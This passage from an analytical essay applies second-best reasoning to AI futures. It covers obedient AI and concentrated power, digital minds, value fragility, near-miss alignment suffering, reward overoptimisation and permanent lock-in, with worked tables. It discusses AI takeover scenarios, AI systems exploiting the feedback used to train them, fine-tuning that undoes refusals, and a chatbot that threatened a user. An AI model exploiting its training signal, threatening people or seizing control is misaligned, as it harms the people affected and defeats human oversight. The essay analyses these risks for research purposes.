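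Defenders of alignment research can reply that every good outcome requires it. In the table, the best case does require obedience, and a world with shared power but disobedient AI has a shortfall of 20. But the cement ideal also required the tax, which did harm while the monopoly remained, so the reply doesn't show that obedience helps while power remains concentrated. The reply is also a little too strong, because Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a misaligned AI might be less inclined to seek power if its goals were limited, like having fun tonight, instead of open-ended, like maximising pleasure.

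The danger of misuse depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it served everyone whose interests matter, there would be no outsiders to harm, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment does not by definition imply misuse. In practice, designers can use the training methods meant for alignment to replace an AI's goals with their own, and a small amount of extra training can undo a model's refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about AI that reliably carries out plans but does not reliably refuse malicious ones. An AI whose goals stayed fixed when its operators changed their minds would be harder to use for long schemes, but it could become misaligned as people's wishes changed.

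MacAskill recommends trying to give AI good values as well as making it accept correction, so that it could push back against a leader's worst ideas as a decent adviser would. Developers could also train systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers. In the example, these measures would reduce the 35% without giving up the benefits of alignment.

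*Position* (2026), a paper by alignment researchers, matches alignment techniques to the ways people could use them to control information, and presents evidence that some people already do so. This supports the claim that alignment methods can serve whoever holds power, but not the claim that people would be better off with unaligned systems. Concentrated power is not enough to establish a catastrophe either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a convincing argument also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The case for a reversal is therefore coherent, but it does not establish which row of the table resembles the real world.

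### Vast scale without right treatment

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how a rich and peaceful future could still lose most of its possible value. One of their examples is digital minds, computer programs that might have experiences and interests of their own. They could greatly outnumber biological people, and the law might treat them as property, as it treats software today. Such a future would have a large population but would treat its digital minds wrongly.

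Suppose there are 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 10. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 billion digital minds under the total view in population ethics.

| Digital minds | Welfare of each mind | Total welfare (billions) | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 billion, treated well | 5 | 5,100 | 100% |
| 1,000 billion, treated poorly | 0.1 | 200 | 4% |
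| 1,000 billion, treated cruelly | −1 | −900 | −18% |

Without digital minds, rules to protect them make no difference, so the future is worth 100 with or without them. When the minds have lives barely worth living, scale still helps, and the future has a shortfall of 4,900. When their lives are bad, scale causes a reversal of 1,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasise that the loss could be huge even if the minds don't suffer, because they could still be much worse off than they might have been.

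The verdict also depends on population ethics. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 1, each poorly treated mind counts as −0.9, and the future is worth 90 without digital minds and −810 with them. Adding these minds is therefore disastrous on this view, although it doubles the future's value on the total view.

Giving digital minds more rights would not always be better. If they could vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon form a large majority. If human values deserve special weight, the future might then lose almost everything of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that owning a digital mind may be wrong even if it enjoys its work, and that switching it off may be a death. Protest helped correct many earlier injustices, but it might not expose these mistakes because, as Forethought's *Convergence and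 Compromise* points out, people could design digital minds that never complain.

Animal farming is the closest real example of abundance without right treatment. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but it now raises more than 70 billion land animals a year for slaughter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. The number of animals can be measured, but weighing their suffering against human prosperity requires a moral judgement. The example is good evidence that abundance does not bring right treatment by itself, and more disputable evidence that abundance without right treatment can make the world worse.

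Obedient AI would not provide right treatment either if the people it obeyed did not care about right treatment. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that AI aligned with a whole society's present values could preserve that society's moral mistakes and even make them permanent.

### Goals that nearly match human values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that unless human values shape the future in reliable detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". Human values have many parts, and losing one could mean losing nearly everything. For example, an AI that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom might use its resources to repeat one excellent experience forever. He has also compared values to a phone number, because dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90% like the intended person.

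This is a shortfall argument. In the product model from the last section, it corresponds to one factor being close to zero. If two important values are missing, almost all the gain comes only when the second is restored. A closer match may therefore bring little benefit until it is nearly perfect, but the argument doesn't imply that it does harm.

The argument may also be less specific to AI than it first seems. *Convergence and Compromise* describes two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, on which only happiness and suffering matter. They could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and each would then consider the other's ideal future nearly worthless. If disagreements this small matter that much, a future shaped by other humans is also likely to be nearly worthless by one's own standards.

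Davidson doubts that AI goals will be so alien, because AI systems and people seem to sort the world into similar concepts. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing Earth while it used resources elsewhere. That could be a mostly-great future on an easygoing view, but on a linear view it could be worth almost nothing unless the AI also used those other resources well.

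In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that getting alignment mostly right but slightly wrong could produce astronomical amounts of suffering, and that promoting one's values more successfully can sometimes make the future worse by those same values. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips may have little reason to create minds, whereas an AI that nearly shares human values might create enormous numbers of them, because people value life and experience, but give them terrible lives.

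The essay calls the resulting pattern a "Laffer-type curve". In economics, the Laffer curve shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate increases. Here, alignment research might first increase suffering and then reduce it.

A simple model has two conditions, that the AI wants minds to exist and that it knows what is good for them. Without the first condition there are no minds, and the future is worth 0. With both it is worth 100. With only the first, the minds suffer, and the future is worth −100w, where w is the weight of that suffering compared with the good that was possible. If alignment research gives each condition an independent probability q of being met, the expected value is

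100q² − 100wq(1 − q).

| Probability of meeting each condition | Value if w = 0.1 | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 4.4 | −12.5 | −68.8 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 0 | −75 |
| 75% | 54.4 | 37.5 | −18.8 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If w is 1, research lowers expected value until q reaches 25%, and the result is better than no alignment only when q is above 50%. In general, q has to exceed w/(1 + w) for this. MacAskill estimates, allowing for moral uncertainty, that bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things. If the minds in a near miss would suffer as intensely as they could have flourished, q would have to be above 80% for a weight of 4 and above 91% for a weight of 10.

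The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because an AI that learned from people to value minds would probably also learn something about what is good for them. If the two conditions always occurred together, expected value would be 100q, and more research would always help. A wide miss might not be harmless, since an AI with alien goals could create suffering minds as tools. Tomasik's argument shows that a near miss could be worse than a wide one, but not that alignment research makes such an outcome more likely overall.

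### Optimising an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about a machine whose goals leave something out. It relies on four main assumptions:

- People value several features of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The features compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- The machine's goal mentions only some of the features, and always rewards more of those.
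- The machine keeps improving its score until it reaches the maximum.

Under these assumptions, the machine pushes every unlisted feature to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found the conditions under which any incomplete list leads to arbitrarily low value. Roughly, reducing any one feature to its minimum must be ruinous, however much there is of the others.

Suppose the clinic, whose value is the product of its spending on nurses, medicines and rooms, spends 20% of its budget on each and leaves 40% unspent. An automated manager has instructions to increase spending on nurses and medicines equally, and nobody has mentioned rooms.

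| Nurses | Medicines | Rooms | Share of the ideal's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 86.4% |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 54.7% |
| 49% | 49% | 2% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

At first the manager spends idle money, and the clinic improves greatly. Once that money runs out, the manager can improve the items on the list only by taking resources from rooms. An owner who judged the instructions by their early results would think them excellent.

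This case combines both patterns. While the list is incomplete, stronger optimisation eventually causes a reversal. Adding only one of several missing features causes no reversal in a clinic like this one, because the result stays at zero until the list is complete, much as in Yudkowsky's argument. The theorem of the second best concerns someone who knows the full value function but cannot meet one of the ideal's conditions, whereas this manager could reach the ideal but has the wrong value function.

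Changing the assumptions can prevent the collapse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the outcome can be better if the machine leaves unlisted features as they are, or if people can update the list as the world changes. A manager who had to keep rooms at 20% would stop at 86.4% of the ideal's value. A manager with a limited goal, such as raising nurses and medicines to a third each and then stopping, would leave rooms at 20% and give the clinic 60% of the ideal's value. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the theorem as a route to catastrophe that does not depend on an AI seeking power.

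In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues showed that when a system can choose among all possible ways of behaving, the only useful substitute goal that can never mislead it is one that ranks those behaviours exactly as the true goal does. The same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large scoring model to represent what people really wanted, trained other models to imitate its scores, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The large model's score typically rose at first and then fell. Larger imitations trained on more data generally did better.

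According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early evidence suggests that more capable AI systems are more likely to exploit the feedback people use to train them, and it is unclear whether existing research on misalignment will be enough as systems improve.

### Which condition comes first

A temporary loss can be worth accepting if the second condition soon follows, as with the council that needed both buses and a charge. In the takeover table, if neither condition holds at the start, sharing power first leaves value at 70, and then making AI obedient raises it to 90. Making AI obedient first lowers value to 60, and the people who gain power may then prevent it from being shared.

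In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill explains how rulers might hold power permanently. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over police and military machines, and store copies in several places. Whenever the AI's successors changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still followed the same goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who approve of them. Once settlers occupy other star systems, attackers may be unable to dislodge them, so the initial division of space could last.

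A government could make its power permanent in stages, using 10 years of security to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government with a 10% chance of losing power in every period has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% but halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

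Sharing power first can make AI less safe, because countries or companies racing to build advanced AI each have a reason to neglect safety. MacAskill notes that one country with a secure lead could slow down, but that such a lead also increases the risk of a single, extremely powerful government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore look for measures that reduce both dangers, such as easing the race, requiring outside risk assessments before release and making companies liable for harm. If these measures work, reformers don't have to choose which danger to address first.

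Meeting one condition can also make another easier to meet. *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether abundance would lead people to act more morally, since rich people soon have most of what they want for themselves and might spend the rest on others. But billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Some people may also want ever more galaxies for themselves. Abundance alone is therefore a weak reason to expect people to treat others rightly.

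Shared power may help more, because people with different moral views could trade. If most people care little about digital minds but treating them well takes few resources, a minority that cares a great deal could trade for better treatment. People who want common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians used the other galaxies, leaving both groups close to their ideals. Trade works less well when both sides want all the resources for incompatible uses. It is also less likely when only a few people hold power, because they may not include anyone with the right moral view.

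Trade without protection against threats could produce another reversal. One group might demand resources from another by threatening to create something the other finds horrifying. Suppose that resources used to carry out such threats do ten times as much harm as the same resources would do good if used well. If 10% of resources went into carrying out threats, the harm would outweigh the good from the other 90%. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that such threats could make a future worse than extinction. Much the same technology that makes contracts reliable could also make a constitution unchangeable, so whether it helps depends on who sets the terms and whether they can revise them.

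MacAskill proposes keeping later steps possible by making major commitments explicitly temporary. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Like the council's leased buses, they limited the harm a bad first step could do. MacAskill adds that governments might spend a great deal competing for influence whenever such agreements came up for renewal.

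### What researchers have measured

Nobody has observed all four cases for any of these pairs of conditions in a world with advanced AI. The evidence so far covers only small parts of the arguments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of one leading chatbot that threatened a user, which no one had intended. It is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow a loss of control. On misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies that asked people to plan a biological attack. Those with access to a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than those using only the internet. They also cite 2025 reports by AI companies suggesting that newer models were becoming more useful for such work.

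The estimates for the whole future have changed in response to arguments, not measurements. MacAskill once thought a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1% of the best achievable value on average. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

Gao and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a proper comparison because they could vary how hard they optimised and check the result against a known true score. Similar experiments could test parts of the case about concentrated power. Researchers could give several AI systems the same simulated request to help with a coup, varying how reliably each system follows instructions and whether it is also trained to obey the law. They would learn whether obedience increases the help a would-be ruler receives and how much legal training reduces it, but not how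 likely a coup is or how bad its results would be.
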